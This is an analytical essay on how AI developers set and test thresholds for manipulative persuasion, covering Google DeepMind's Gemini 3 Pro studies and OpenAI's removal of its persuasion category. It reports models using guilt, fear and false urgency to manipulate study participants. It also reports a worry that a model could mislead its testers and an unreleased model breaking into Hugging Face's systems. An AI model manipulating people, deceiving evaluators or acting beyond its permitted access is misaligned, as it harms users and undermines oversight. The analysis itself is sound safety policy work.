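Google DeepMind used an earlier, smaller study of this kind to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached its manipulation CCL (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The company recruited 610 people in Britain. The 421 in the adversarial group chatted with a model that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative techniques it could use, while the other 189 read cards. On most measures, the model changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did, but not significantly more than its predecessor did. Google DeepMind concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that the model had not reached the CCL.

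Even if the threshold is precise, measurement error means that a study of this size can only roughly estimate a model's persuasive effect. If 30 per cent of the card group and 46 per cent of the AI group signed a petition, the odds ratio would be about 2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.9. The company could be confident that the model was below a threshold of 4, but not that it was below a threshold of 2.5.

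It is harder to judge what "did not near" means, because no figure for the alert threshold appears in Google DeepMind's account of the manipulation tests, the framework, or the larger study. There may be no single figure, since Google says an alert threshold may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. The same assessment does give some points of reference for hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but none of 13 more realistic ones, which the company took as confirmation that it was below the CCL.

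Google DeepMind has published less about its later models. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company had given only a quick summary of its framework tests. According to that summary, the model had reached no alert threshold that Gemini 3 Pro had not already reached. In July, Google DeepMind still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, although it continues to publish shorter model cards. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticised the framework more generally for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

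An outsider can therefore learn how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. They could also repeat the test, because King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company was releasing the materials. But without knowing the threshold, they couldn't tell whether a new result should trigger a response.

### Finance, policy and health

The larger study, published in March 2026, had 10,101 participants in nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (policy, finance or health) and country (Britain, the United States or India). The table compares the cards with the model under explicit steering. Each cell gives the share of the card group, then the share of the AI group, with the odds ratio in brackets.

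| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | 47% → 56% (1.46) | 17% → 49% (4.76) | 58% → 59% (1.04) |
| Changed sides | 31% → 49% (2.10) | 35% → 65% (3.44) | 46% → 55% (1.42) |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 34% → 40% (1.34) | 17% → 20% (1.20) | 20% → 21% (1.07) |
| Gave up or staked money | 12% → 15% (1.25) | 52% → 62% (1.52) | 10% → 11% (1.16) |

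Five of the twelve differences could be due to chance. These are the donations in the policy experiments, the requests for financial advice, and every health result except changing sides.

The model affected behaviour much less than beliefs. In finance, it raised the share of people who changed sides by 30 percentage points, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only 10. The manipulation CCL requires a substantial change in both, so a company that measured only beliefs could conclude that a model had reached the CCL when it hadn't. Behavioural measures can also mislead. The researchers count a request to see a professional adviser as a sign that the model succeeded, but a cautious person would also make that request, and a good adviser might talk them out of the model's suggestion.

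The odds ratios depend on how persuasive both the model and the cards were. The ratio was highest in finance and lowest in health. But among people who began on the model's side, the share who came to hold their view more strongly was highest in health, at 59 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in policy and 49 per cent in finance. Health has the lowest ratio because the cards did almost as well as the model there. If only 17 per cent of the card group in health had strengthened their view, as in finance, the odds ratio would have been 7 instead of 1.04.

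Akbulut and colleagues suggest the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from other users ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards contained analysts' opinions. They also think safety training may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions when it discussed health, a subject on which participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. If safety training was the cause, we can infer little from the low ratio about what the model could do for somebody who had removed its safeguards.

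Choosing the cards thus raises the same problem as choosing the humans for a percentile. Google's CCL concerns harm beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI, and the cards stand in for that world. But people in that world would also hear from salesmen, campaigners and relatives, some of whom are much more persuasive than six cards. A company that used weak cards would exaggerate what its model adds, while very persuasive cards could make a dangerous model look harmless.

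### Britain, the United States and India

Results for Indian participants also differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American results did not differ significantly in 7 of 12 comparisons in the paper's table, although the text reports 9 of 14.

Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to sign petitions, ask for advice and give up money on those subjects. The relation between belief and behaviour may therefore vary between countries. A company that tested only British people, as Google DeepMind did for the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, could easily misjudge how a model would affect Indians.

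But we can't tell from these comparisons where the AI was most persuasive, because the researchers combined the people who chatted with the model and the people who read the cards. Perhaps Indian participants were more willing to sign a petition whether they had chatted or read the cards. The policies also varied between countries. Americans discussed work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, while British participants discussed tax on private schools. To see whether the AI's effect differed between countries, we would need a separate odds ratio for each, ideally on the same policy.

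### Manipulative techniques and their results

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative techniques, such as appealing to guilt or fear, making false promises and creating false urgency. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for these techniques and found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering.

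This more than threefold difference had little effect on the participants. Under explicit steering, 49 per cent of those who began on the other side changed their minds about the policy, compared with 46 per cent under non-explicit steering. The shares who signed a petition were 40 and 39 per cent respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Some techniques may be counterproductive. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But these correlations don't establish causation. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both why it made the appeal and why the participant wasn't persuaded.

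Researchers can count a model's attempts to persuade without having to persuade anyone. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes a test that measures how often models try to persuade on conspiracy theories and plainly harmful subjects. Such a test can show whether a model's safeguards work, but attempts may be a poor proxy for changed beliefs. If a threefold increase in manipulative replies hardly changes how many people a model persuades, a threshold based on attempts could trigger strict measures for a model that manipulates often but ineffectively, and miss an effective one that seldom uses the techniques being counted.

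### Persuasion or manipulation

The tests of belief and behaviour don't distinguish good reasons from manipulation, because they count everyone the model influenced. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy". They suggest that the model may have outperformed the cards in finance partly because a conversation helped people understand the technical details. If so, some of the highest odds ratios in the study reflect good teaching. Participants who moved money into the fund the model favoured also counted as successes, whether that was the safe fund or the risky one.

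Comparing the two sets of instructions could isolate the effect of manipulation, since only one told the model to manipulate. Explicit steering raised the share of people who changed sides by about 3 percentage points in policy and finance, but by 14 points in health, from 41 to 55 per cent. On this measure, manipulation seems to have mattered most in health, even though the model had its lowest odds ratios there. But the instructions may have changed more than the amount of manipulation. Health participants rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable, so it may have discussed the subject more freely. The researchers also counted manipulative techniques only in policy.

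A company would also have to define manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues define it by its method, getting around a person's ability to reason. King, who summarised the study for Google DeepMind, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting people's weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices, and contrasts it with using facts to help people choose in their own interest. King's description does not separate how a model influences someone from whether the result is good for them.

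| | The choice benefits the person | The choice harms the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The model gives accurate reasons** | A patient takes a medicine that works | A pensioner buys a risky fund that later collapses |
| **The model exploits fear** | A smoker quits after hearing exaggerated warnings | A patient abandons a medicine that works |

King's two descriptions fit the patient who takes the medicine and the patient who abandons it, but not the pensioner or the smoker. On Akbulut and colleagues' account, the smoker was manipulated even though quitting was good for him, but the pensioner may not have been. They point out that the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so legality depends on both method and result.

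Even if everyone defined manipulation by its method, there would still be borderline cases. The AI that searched the conversations was right on about 95 per cent of clear examples. On a second set of replies, chosen to include difficult cases, it agreed with human judges only 57 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of these replies agreed with the AI slightly more often than chance would predict, and with the other human judges no more often than chance.

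Better training for the judges might settle some of these disagreements, but others could remain because the researchers define an appeal to fear partly as exaggerating a real danger, and exaggeration is a matter of degree. Suppose a model's reply to someone includes the claim that facial recognition "could end privacy as we know it". Experts who know exactly how the technology works and how the claim affected that person might still disagree about whether it is a vivid warning or a manipulative exaggeration.

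Counting all influence makes sense for a safety threshold because Google DeepMind's framework is about outcomes, and a pensioner who loses his savings loses the same amount of money whether he was persuaded by accurate but one-sided reasons or intimidated. But a company that counts all influence should say so before the test. Otherwise, if a model crosses the threshold, the company can claim that most of the effect was honest persuasion and that its promise about manipulation doesn't apply.

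### "Substantially", "high stakes" and "severe scale"

Measuring changes in people's beliefs and behaviour removes one weak inference between a score and harm, but each vague term in Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) still needs a defined cutoff.

"Substantially" is vague in the ordinary way. In finance, the share of people who changed sides rose from 35 to 65 per cent with the model, which most people would probably call a substantial effect. They would probably not say the same of health, where the share who asked for advice rose from 20 to 21 per cent. The rise in petition signatures from 34 to 40 per cent is a borderline case. A company could require 10 extra people in every hundred, but that figure would be a convention. It would also need a separate rule for how long a change must last, which the experiments don't show because they took place in a single sitting.

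The term "high stakes" leaves open what counts as the same kind of context. Choosing a supplement and choosing a cancer treatment are both health decisions, and staking a £1 bonus and investing a pension are both financial decisions, but far more depends on the second choice in each pair. Google DeepMind told participants that they could gain or lose money so that they would take the decisions seriously, but nobody could lose more than a small bonus.

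The company must then combine the results from different contexts. Suppose it counts an odds ratio of 3 for changing sides as substantial. Gemini 3 Pro exceeds this in finance, at 3.44, but averages only about 2.3 across the three subjects. As with GPT-4o's twelve comparisons, the average is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can choose the subject on which the model does best. A separate threshold for each context would make more sense, and the company could then apply some safeguards only in the contexts where the model crosses it. But it would need to decide how finely to divide the contexts, since a model might be good at selling shares and bad at selling insurance.

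Even the full list of contexts would omit some kinds of influence. Google's CCL covers changes that happen as people interact with the model, and the experiments used only one-to-one text conversations. They did not test propaganda that a campaign writes with the model's help, or a model that talks with users by voice every day for a year. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future research study companionship, romance and mental health, where people may be easier to influence than when choosing between two funds.

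"Severe scale" depends on how many people a model reaches and how it affects each of them. Google doesn't say how many lost pensions or abandoned treatments would be severe. In April 2026, it added *tracked capability levels* for models that pose significant risks but fall short of a CCL. It set these levels for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could cause significant but not severe harm through manipulation therefore wouldn't reach any level Google has set for that risk.

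Ethics limits how far experiments can help with this. Researchers can't instruct a model to talk people out of real savings or medicines to find out how often it succeeds, and Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible. They used small sums and invented products instead. Results from such experiments might overstate the danger, since few people have strong opinions about a supplement they have just heard of, and some would give up a small bonus without much thought. But they might also understate it. King says people may be more open to influence when a conversation concerns deeply held personal beliefs, and that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test this ethically.

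A company could learn more about where to set the threshold by monitoring how people misuse a model after its release, as Google's framework does. But by the time the company had enough cases to set the threshold accurately, the people in those cases would already have been harmed, for example by losing their savings or stopping their medicine.

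## How small increases can pass a vague threshold

The sorites argument is usually about whether a word applies. For a developer, it is also about what to do, because each step in the series is a decision to release a model. A company could have a good reason for every release and still end up with a model it would never have approved as a single step from the first.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man in this position. He agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it where it is. He may never turn it down. But at the start of each week he can compare any settings he likes before the dial returns to its previous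 position, so he knows what the high settings feel like.

Every week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But if he keeps going, he will eventually be in so much pain that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers the first to the last.

Quinn thought most of us resemble this man in some way, since we like to eat but also care about how we look. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes the general pattern as repeated acts whose bad effects are insubstantial individually but significant together.

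### Whether any single turn is a mistake

The man clearly ought to stop before the end. Philosophers disagree about whether going on to the end means he must have made a mistake at some particular turn.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that he need not. They compare him to someone writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't stop her from finishing the book, but always reading one more will. They call writing a book a *vague project*, because no definite moment of work completes it and no single moment of idleness ruins it. Such a project requires her to work enough over the whole period. It also permits her to work at a given moment, even when she would enjoy another article more and could read it without harming the book.

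The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. He must stop at a setting that gives him an acceptable amount of both money and freedom from pain. Once he has made enough money, he may stop at any setting, even though one more turn would earn him more and he wouldn't notice the added pain.

It matters that the self-torturer faces a series of choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by too little for him to notice. Barry can reasonably accept, even if he is already in as much pain as a self-torturer who ought to stop. He faces only one choice, so he doesn't have to consider how much pain a series of such choices would add up to.

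Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the money stops being worth the pain at some turn, but it is vague which one. In his example, each turn brings money worth 5 units, while the total pain starts at 1 unit and grows by about a third with each turn. Up to setting 10, the money from each turn outweighs the pain it adds. The next turn adds nearly 6 units of pain for 5 units of money, and by setting 16 the man is worse off than if he had never started. Real preferences are less exact, so the turning point becomes a zone of borderline settings, and Elson thinks the man should stop somewhere inside it. He concedes that his solution works best when each increase in pain is small but noticeable. If the man can't feel the difference, it is hard for any theory to explain why he should refuse the money.

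A developer might defend a release by saying that the new model is no worse than the last one in any way that matters. If Elson is right, this claim is false for at least one release in a dangerous series, though nobody may be able to say which. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the claim could be true of every release and still not justify the series.

For persuasion, Elson's view seems closer to the facts. In the election example, each extra tenth of a point in the margin slightly raised the trailing side's chance of winning, so every step did some harm, even if nobody would have noticed it. But a company that can't quantify this harm may still find Tenenbaum and Raffman's permission useful, because it lets the company hold back a model on the grounds that the series has gone far enough, without proving that this model is the dangerous one. The permission is less useful to outsiders,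 because it doesn't identify any release at which the company was obliged to stop.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also point out that risk can build up even when each step is equally risky. If every cigarette carries the same small chance of causing a cancerous mutation, someone who smokes for decades will probably get cancer. Similarly, if each of 20 releases had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to a severe manipulation campaign, the chance of at least one campaign would be 33 per cent. A company could keep each model's risk under 3 per cent without limiting the total risk across releases.

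### From the dial to model releases

A developer's position matches the self-torturer's in some respects better than in others.

| The self-torturer | A developer releasing a series of models | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings | Its tests often can't tell a model from its predecessor | Partial, because a larger study could |
| Each turn earns him $10,000 | Each release brings in customers and revenue | Close |
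| He can never turn the dial down | Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public | Partial, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers |
| He would give up the money to return to 0 | People harmed by the latest model would prefer the first one | Weak, because the company itself may not want to go back |
| He can try any setting before he decides | It can test its new model against its old ones | Weak, because it can't test models that don't exist yet |

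The fourth row shows the most important difference. The self-torturer receives both the money and the pain, so he has a reason to stop even if he is entirely selfish. A developer receives the revenue, while most of the harm from manipulation falls on voters, savers and patients. The developer might never be willing to pay to undo its own releases, so it can't rely on self-interest to decide when to stop.

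The fifth row also makes the developer's decision harder. The self-torturer has felt the high settings and knows that the dial leads to agony, but a developer doesn't know whether its models will ever become dangerously persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models bring diminishing returns, and persuasion may have a natural limit. Five more small increases might therefore do little harm, and a company that stopped early would then have given up useful models for nothing.

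Even the self-torturer might detect the small differences. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a suggestion by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy that the self-torturer try each setting many times and record how he describes it. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent of the time, which would be evidence that the second hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that he has to care about this, because he may care only about how he feels now. A developer should care about a difference in frequency, because it is concerned with how many people its model influences. But it has to run a large enough study to find one.

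### Five increases that a study would probably miss

Suppose a company has 300 people talk to each new model and another 300 talk to its predecessor, then counts how many in each group sign a petition afterwards. With the original model, 30 per cent sign. Each of the next five models raises the share by 4 percentage points. The company treats a rise as real only if it is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

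With groups of this size, the measured difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it must reach about 7.5 points to be significant. The company has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of about 11 points, but it will usually miss a true rise of 4.

| Model | Share who sign | Chance of detecting a rise over the previous model | Chance of detecting a rise over the original model |
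|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 34% | 18% | 18% |
| Second | 38% | 17% | 54% |
| Third | 42% | 17% | 87% |
| Fourth | 46% | 17% | 98% |
| Fifth | 50% | 16% | over 99% |

If the company recruits new people each time it compares a model with its predecessor, it has a 39 per cent chance of finding no significant rise in any of the five studies, and about an 80 per cent chance of finding at most one. It could honestly report after nearly every release that the new model showed no significant increase in persuasiveness, while the share of people who signed rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

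Finding no significant difference does not show that there is no difference. If the first new model scored exactly 4 points above the original, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to 11.5 points. That range is compatible with both no change and a rise nearly three times the measured one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point rise, the company would need about 2,100 people in each group, seven times as many.

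Comparing each new model with the original works better because the increases add up while the standard error stays about the same. By the third new model, the company is very likely to know that persuasion has risen. It still doesn't know whether the rise is dangerous, and a 12-point rise may be a borderline case of a substantial one. But the company can judge the full 12-point rise instead of three separate 4-point rises.

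This only works if the baseline is fixed. If a company changed the petition or paid participants differently, it might mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the model. It would also have to retest the original model on new participants from time to time, because the old score could become outdated if people become warier of chatbots.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Google DeepMind made both kinds of comparison when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the model differed significantly from the cards but not from its predecessor.

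Google DeepMind had good reason to compare the new model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had already released the older model, so the comparison could show whether the new one would suddenly add to a risk the company had already accepted. But the comparison was poorly suited to detecting a gradual increase. If 421 people had talked with each model, and 30 per cent had changed their minds after talking with the older one, the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 9 percentage points, and could easily have missed a rise of 4.

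Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions from Google DeepMind to persuade. The company saw no evidence that this made the model more effective. The techniques may well have made no difference, since the larger study later found little connection between how often a model used them and how many people it persuaded. But the company could also have missed a modest gain in effectiveness.

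The comparison with the cards guards against this problem, as long as Google DeepMind uses equivalent cards for later models. Nothing in the assessment shows that Gemini models have drifted past a threshold. The danger would arise if the company or its readers treated the lack of a significant increase over the last model as enough to approve the next one.

As a second safeguard in its framework, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. When it updates that model, it looks for material improvements since the last version it fully assessed, which may not be the most recent one. If five updates each added 4 points without a new full assessment, Google would be checking whether a 20-point improvement was material.

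Google's first check of an update could miss a gain in persuasion. Full experiments with hundreds of people would be slow and expensive for every update, so Google first considers features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run lighter, automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. But a model can become more persuasive without getting bigger, as GPT-4o apparently did when OpenAI changed its post-training, and automated persuasion tests often disagree with one another. Each new full assessment also becomes the point of comparison for later updates, so the fixed baseline is again the safeguard against drift from one assessment to the next.

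### Alert thresholds that can move

Google can change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, but this depends partly on a judgement that the model's capabilities "remain distant" from the CCL. It may also adjust a threshold when models are improving so quickly that the warning would come too late.

An alert threshold is a guess about which test results should cause concern, and a company may learn that it guessed badly. In the hacking tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many of the original hard challenges as Gemini 2.5 models had. Google DeepMind had expected models to outgrow these challenges, so it had developed the more realistic ones that Gemini 3 Pro failed. If the company had kept relying on the old challenges alone, almost every future model would have set off the alert, whether it was near the CCL or far below it.

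"Distant" is vague too. Suppose the alert threshold on the petition test is 40 per cent. A model scores 41, and the company judges it distant from the CCL and raises the threshold to 45. The next model scores 46, which is hardly different from 41, so the company judges it distant too and raises the threshold to 50. If the CCL were a score of 60, everyone could see that the gap had shrunk from 19 points to 14. But the manipulation CCL has no number, so the company could keep making the same judgement without any visible sign that the gap was closing.

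Google DeepMind's results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how a revised method can complicate comparisons over time. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold in this area. The company at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but later concluded that it had not. In September 2025 the company updated its framework. It then found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions.

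Google DeepMind explained that its new method considers the additional harm a model would probably cause in the real world, while the old one focused mainly on capability. This is a sensible change, because a model can answer more biology questions correctly without giving a terrorist anything he couldn't find online. The company also kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The results don't show that it moved the threshold to suit its model. But it didn't report how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared under the old method, so an outsider can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new method.

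### Counting other companies' models

When Google decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, it may also consider whether another company has already made a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards available to the public. If so, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may lower its recommended security level for similar reasons.

This reasoning is sound for a single release, as is the argument for OpenAI's similar exception. If Google held its model back, honest users would lose it, while a fraudster could keep using the less protected model. Google also says that some protective measures do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

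However, the baseline can rise over a series of releases whether a company compares its model with rivals or with predecessors. Suppose the most persuasive public model gets 30 per cent of people to sign the petition. Company A releases a model that gets 34 per cent and calls it similarly capable. Company B treats A's model as the new standard and releases one that gets 38 per cent. A follows with 42, B with 46 and A with 50. Each company can say that it added little risk, because no release is more than 4 points above the best model already available, but together they have added 20 points.

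The framework partly limits this effect. The baseline for the manipulation CCL is a world without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't change whether a model has reached the CCL. The release affects only what Google then decides to do, and Google weighs other models alongside factors such as the strength of its safeguards and how widely it plans to release the model.

The number of people a model reaches matters especially for persuasion. Suppose a small company releases a highly persuasive model that 50,000 people use, and a larger company then releases an equally persuasive model to a billion people. The second release could add far more risk than the first, but if the larger company compared only the two models' capabilities, it would conclude that it had added almost none.

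## Whether to keep a commitment whose threshold is vague

A developer that can't say where dangerous persuasion begins could decide to promise nothing about it. OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025. Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty and added a threshold five months later.

### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Tracking means testing each major model for the capability and preparing safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI didn't publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, but there are arguments on both sides for all five.

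| Criterion | OpenAI's definition | Why persuasion might fail | Why it might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path from the capability to severe harm | The path runs through many people's separate decisions | A campaign with a better chatbot could win a close election |
| Measurable | Tests closely track the potential for that harm | Nobody has linked a persuasion score to severe harm | Experiments can measure changes in belief and behaviour |
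| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Most manipulation costs people votes or savings | A manipulated public could support a war |
| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Propaganda and fraud are old | A million private conversations for almost nothing would be new |
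| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Opinions shift slowly and can shift back | People who have changed their minds may not want to change back |

The bar for severity is very high. Karnofsky's lower figure for a threat worth a tripwire was only $10 billion in damage.

OpenAI explains the removal in one sentence, which says that its framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't name the criterion they fail. The reference to severe harms suggests that they fail on severity, as does OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal's statement to Axios that the framework's purpose is "to focus on catastrophic risks". The blogger thezvi concluded instead, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that persuasion must have failed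 the last criterion, because he could find no other technical explanation.

OpenAI didn't give vagueness as a reason. The closest anyone came at the time was an AI safety researcher outside the company, who spoke anonymously to Fortune for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He said manipulation is hard to test for before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

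Difficulty of measurement may have played a part, since measurability is one of the five criteria, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the same update, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. It moved them to a new list of *research categories*, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, in some cases because researchers can't yet measure them rigorously. For each category, OpenAI promises to develop better tests and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. If persuasion had merely been hard to measure, it would have belonged on this list too, but OpenAI left it off both this list and the list of tracked categories.

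Other categories still cover a small part of the risk. One research category is a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and OpenAI includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which an attacker tricks people into helping. A model could therefore attract attention for tricking an employee into revealing a password, but not for changing the opinions of a million voters.

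### What replaced the threshold

OpenAI now relies on measures that apply however persuasive a model is. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also cites the Model Spec, a document describing how OpenAI's models should behave, which OpenAI says prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI has since rebuilt the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

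The company also argues that many of the problems need solutions from society. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and it has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. These records could help someone who comes across a fake video, but they would do little for someone who knows he is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing.

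The new measures have one clear advantage over the old threshold. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigns apply even to a model that argues no better than an ordinary person. The old framework allowed the company to release such a model despite the harm it could do at scale.

But these measures don't become stricter as models improve. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to contact 20,000 people a day, one in a hundred sends money, and OpenAI's investigators shut him down after ten days. By then he has defrauded 2,000 people. If the next model persuades three in a hundred, he will defraud 6,000 in the same ten days. To keep the number at 2,000, OpenAI would have to shut him down in a little over three days. Unless it measures how persuasive the new model is before release, OpenAI will learn that it needs faster investigations only after more people have been defrauded.

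OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive abilities, but Goldman and Kahn report that it no longer assesses them for this risk before release. A later failure unrelated to persuasion shows why it is dangerous to rely on monitoring without a good estimate of what a model can do. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

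OpenAI had also shown that it could take precautions over persuasion without a threshold to trigger them. In February 2025 it released its deep research model in ChatGPT, where it searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI held the model back from its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. The framework didn't require this, because the model hadn't reached the High level.

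This was a sensible place to be cautious, since a propagandist who wants thousands of texts would rather have a program request them than type into ChatGPT. The restriction also supports the view that a company can respond to a borderline case by judgement alone. But OpenAI had not promised what it would do in such a case, so outsiders could not say when the restriction should end, or object if it ended too soon. The framework may also have contributed to this caution, because OpenAI was still rating its models for persuasion in February 2025 and so had to think about the question before each release.

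### Dangers that society can't be left to absorb

In thezvi's view, OpenAI was right to include persuasion in its first framework and wrong to drop it entirely. He accepts that society must deal with many forms of persuasion, and that a company can reasonably leave out a harm that people can correct once it begins. But he doubts that people could correct the harm at the upper levels. A law on labelling AI content would not stop a model that had reached the old Critical level and could convince almost anyone, even if lawmakers knew the model was coming. He thinks OpenAI shouldn't leave society to deal with the High level either.

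thezvi's main argument concerns the word "irremediable". We normally correct a harm by noticing it, agreeing that it is bad and doing something about it. A sufficiently persuasive model could interfere with all of this, because the people who would have to act might no longer want to. It could also convince its testers that it wasn't especially persuasive. He believes the problem starts well below the Critical level.

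The evidence on current models favours OpenAI here. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months, and nothing suggests that participants lost the ability to reconsider. But those results are weak evidence about a model that could convince nearly everyone. OpenAI wrote its framework to prepare for models that don't exist yet, which is why it keeps Critical levels for hacking and biological weapons.

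Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said in Fortune that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. If she is right, "society" is a poor answer to the question of who will absorb the harm, because the people most exposed are often the least protected.

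Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies give a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, one level below the level at which the company would have had to hold them back. This doesn't prove that OpenAI acted for that reason, since a company that honestly thought the category was a mistake would have made the same change. But the new framework also removed the Low and Medium levels, so readers could no longer follow a model's progress towards High in any category.

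*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis that is otherwise severe on the company, supports the removal of persuasion, which some other outside critics wanted reversed. Its author worries somewhat about manipulation and deception, but less about models that change people's views, which is what OpenAI had been measuring. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A highly persuasive model of that kind might do a lot of good, but the old levels would still have counted its persuasiveness as a risk. This is a serious objection to the old threshold, but it is a better argument for a threshold about manipulation than for having none.

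### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's choices

Google DeepMind chose that kind of threshold when it added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative said it had developed a new set of tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

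Google keeps persuasion in its framework but recommends only its lowest security level at the manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to be slow and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI started from similar reasoning, looking to society for many of the answers, but concluded that persuasion didn't belong in its framework.

Google's conclusion fits these premises better. If a harm would unfold slowly, a company has time to measure it and less need to lock everything down at once. That justifies starting with a mild step, but not doing nothing. Still, thezvi's objection also applies to Google. The security levels exist to stop people stealing a model, and a thief could remove its safeguards and use it anywhere. Google's single manipulation CCL covers both a model that slightly exceeds the threshold, for which light security is reasonable, and one that could convince almost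 anyone, for which it is much less reasonable.

Anthropic took a third position by measuring persuasion early, in the experiments with paid writers, without turning the results into a commitment. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to include it. thezvi noted in April 2025 that persuasion was also missing from other companies' comparable frameworks.

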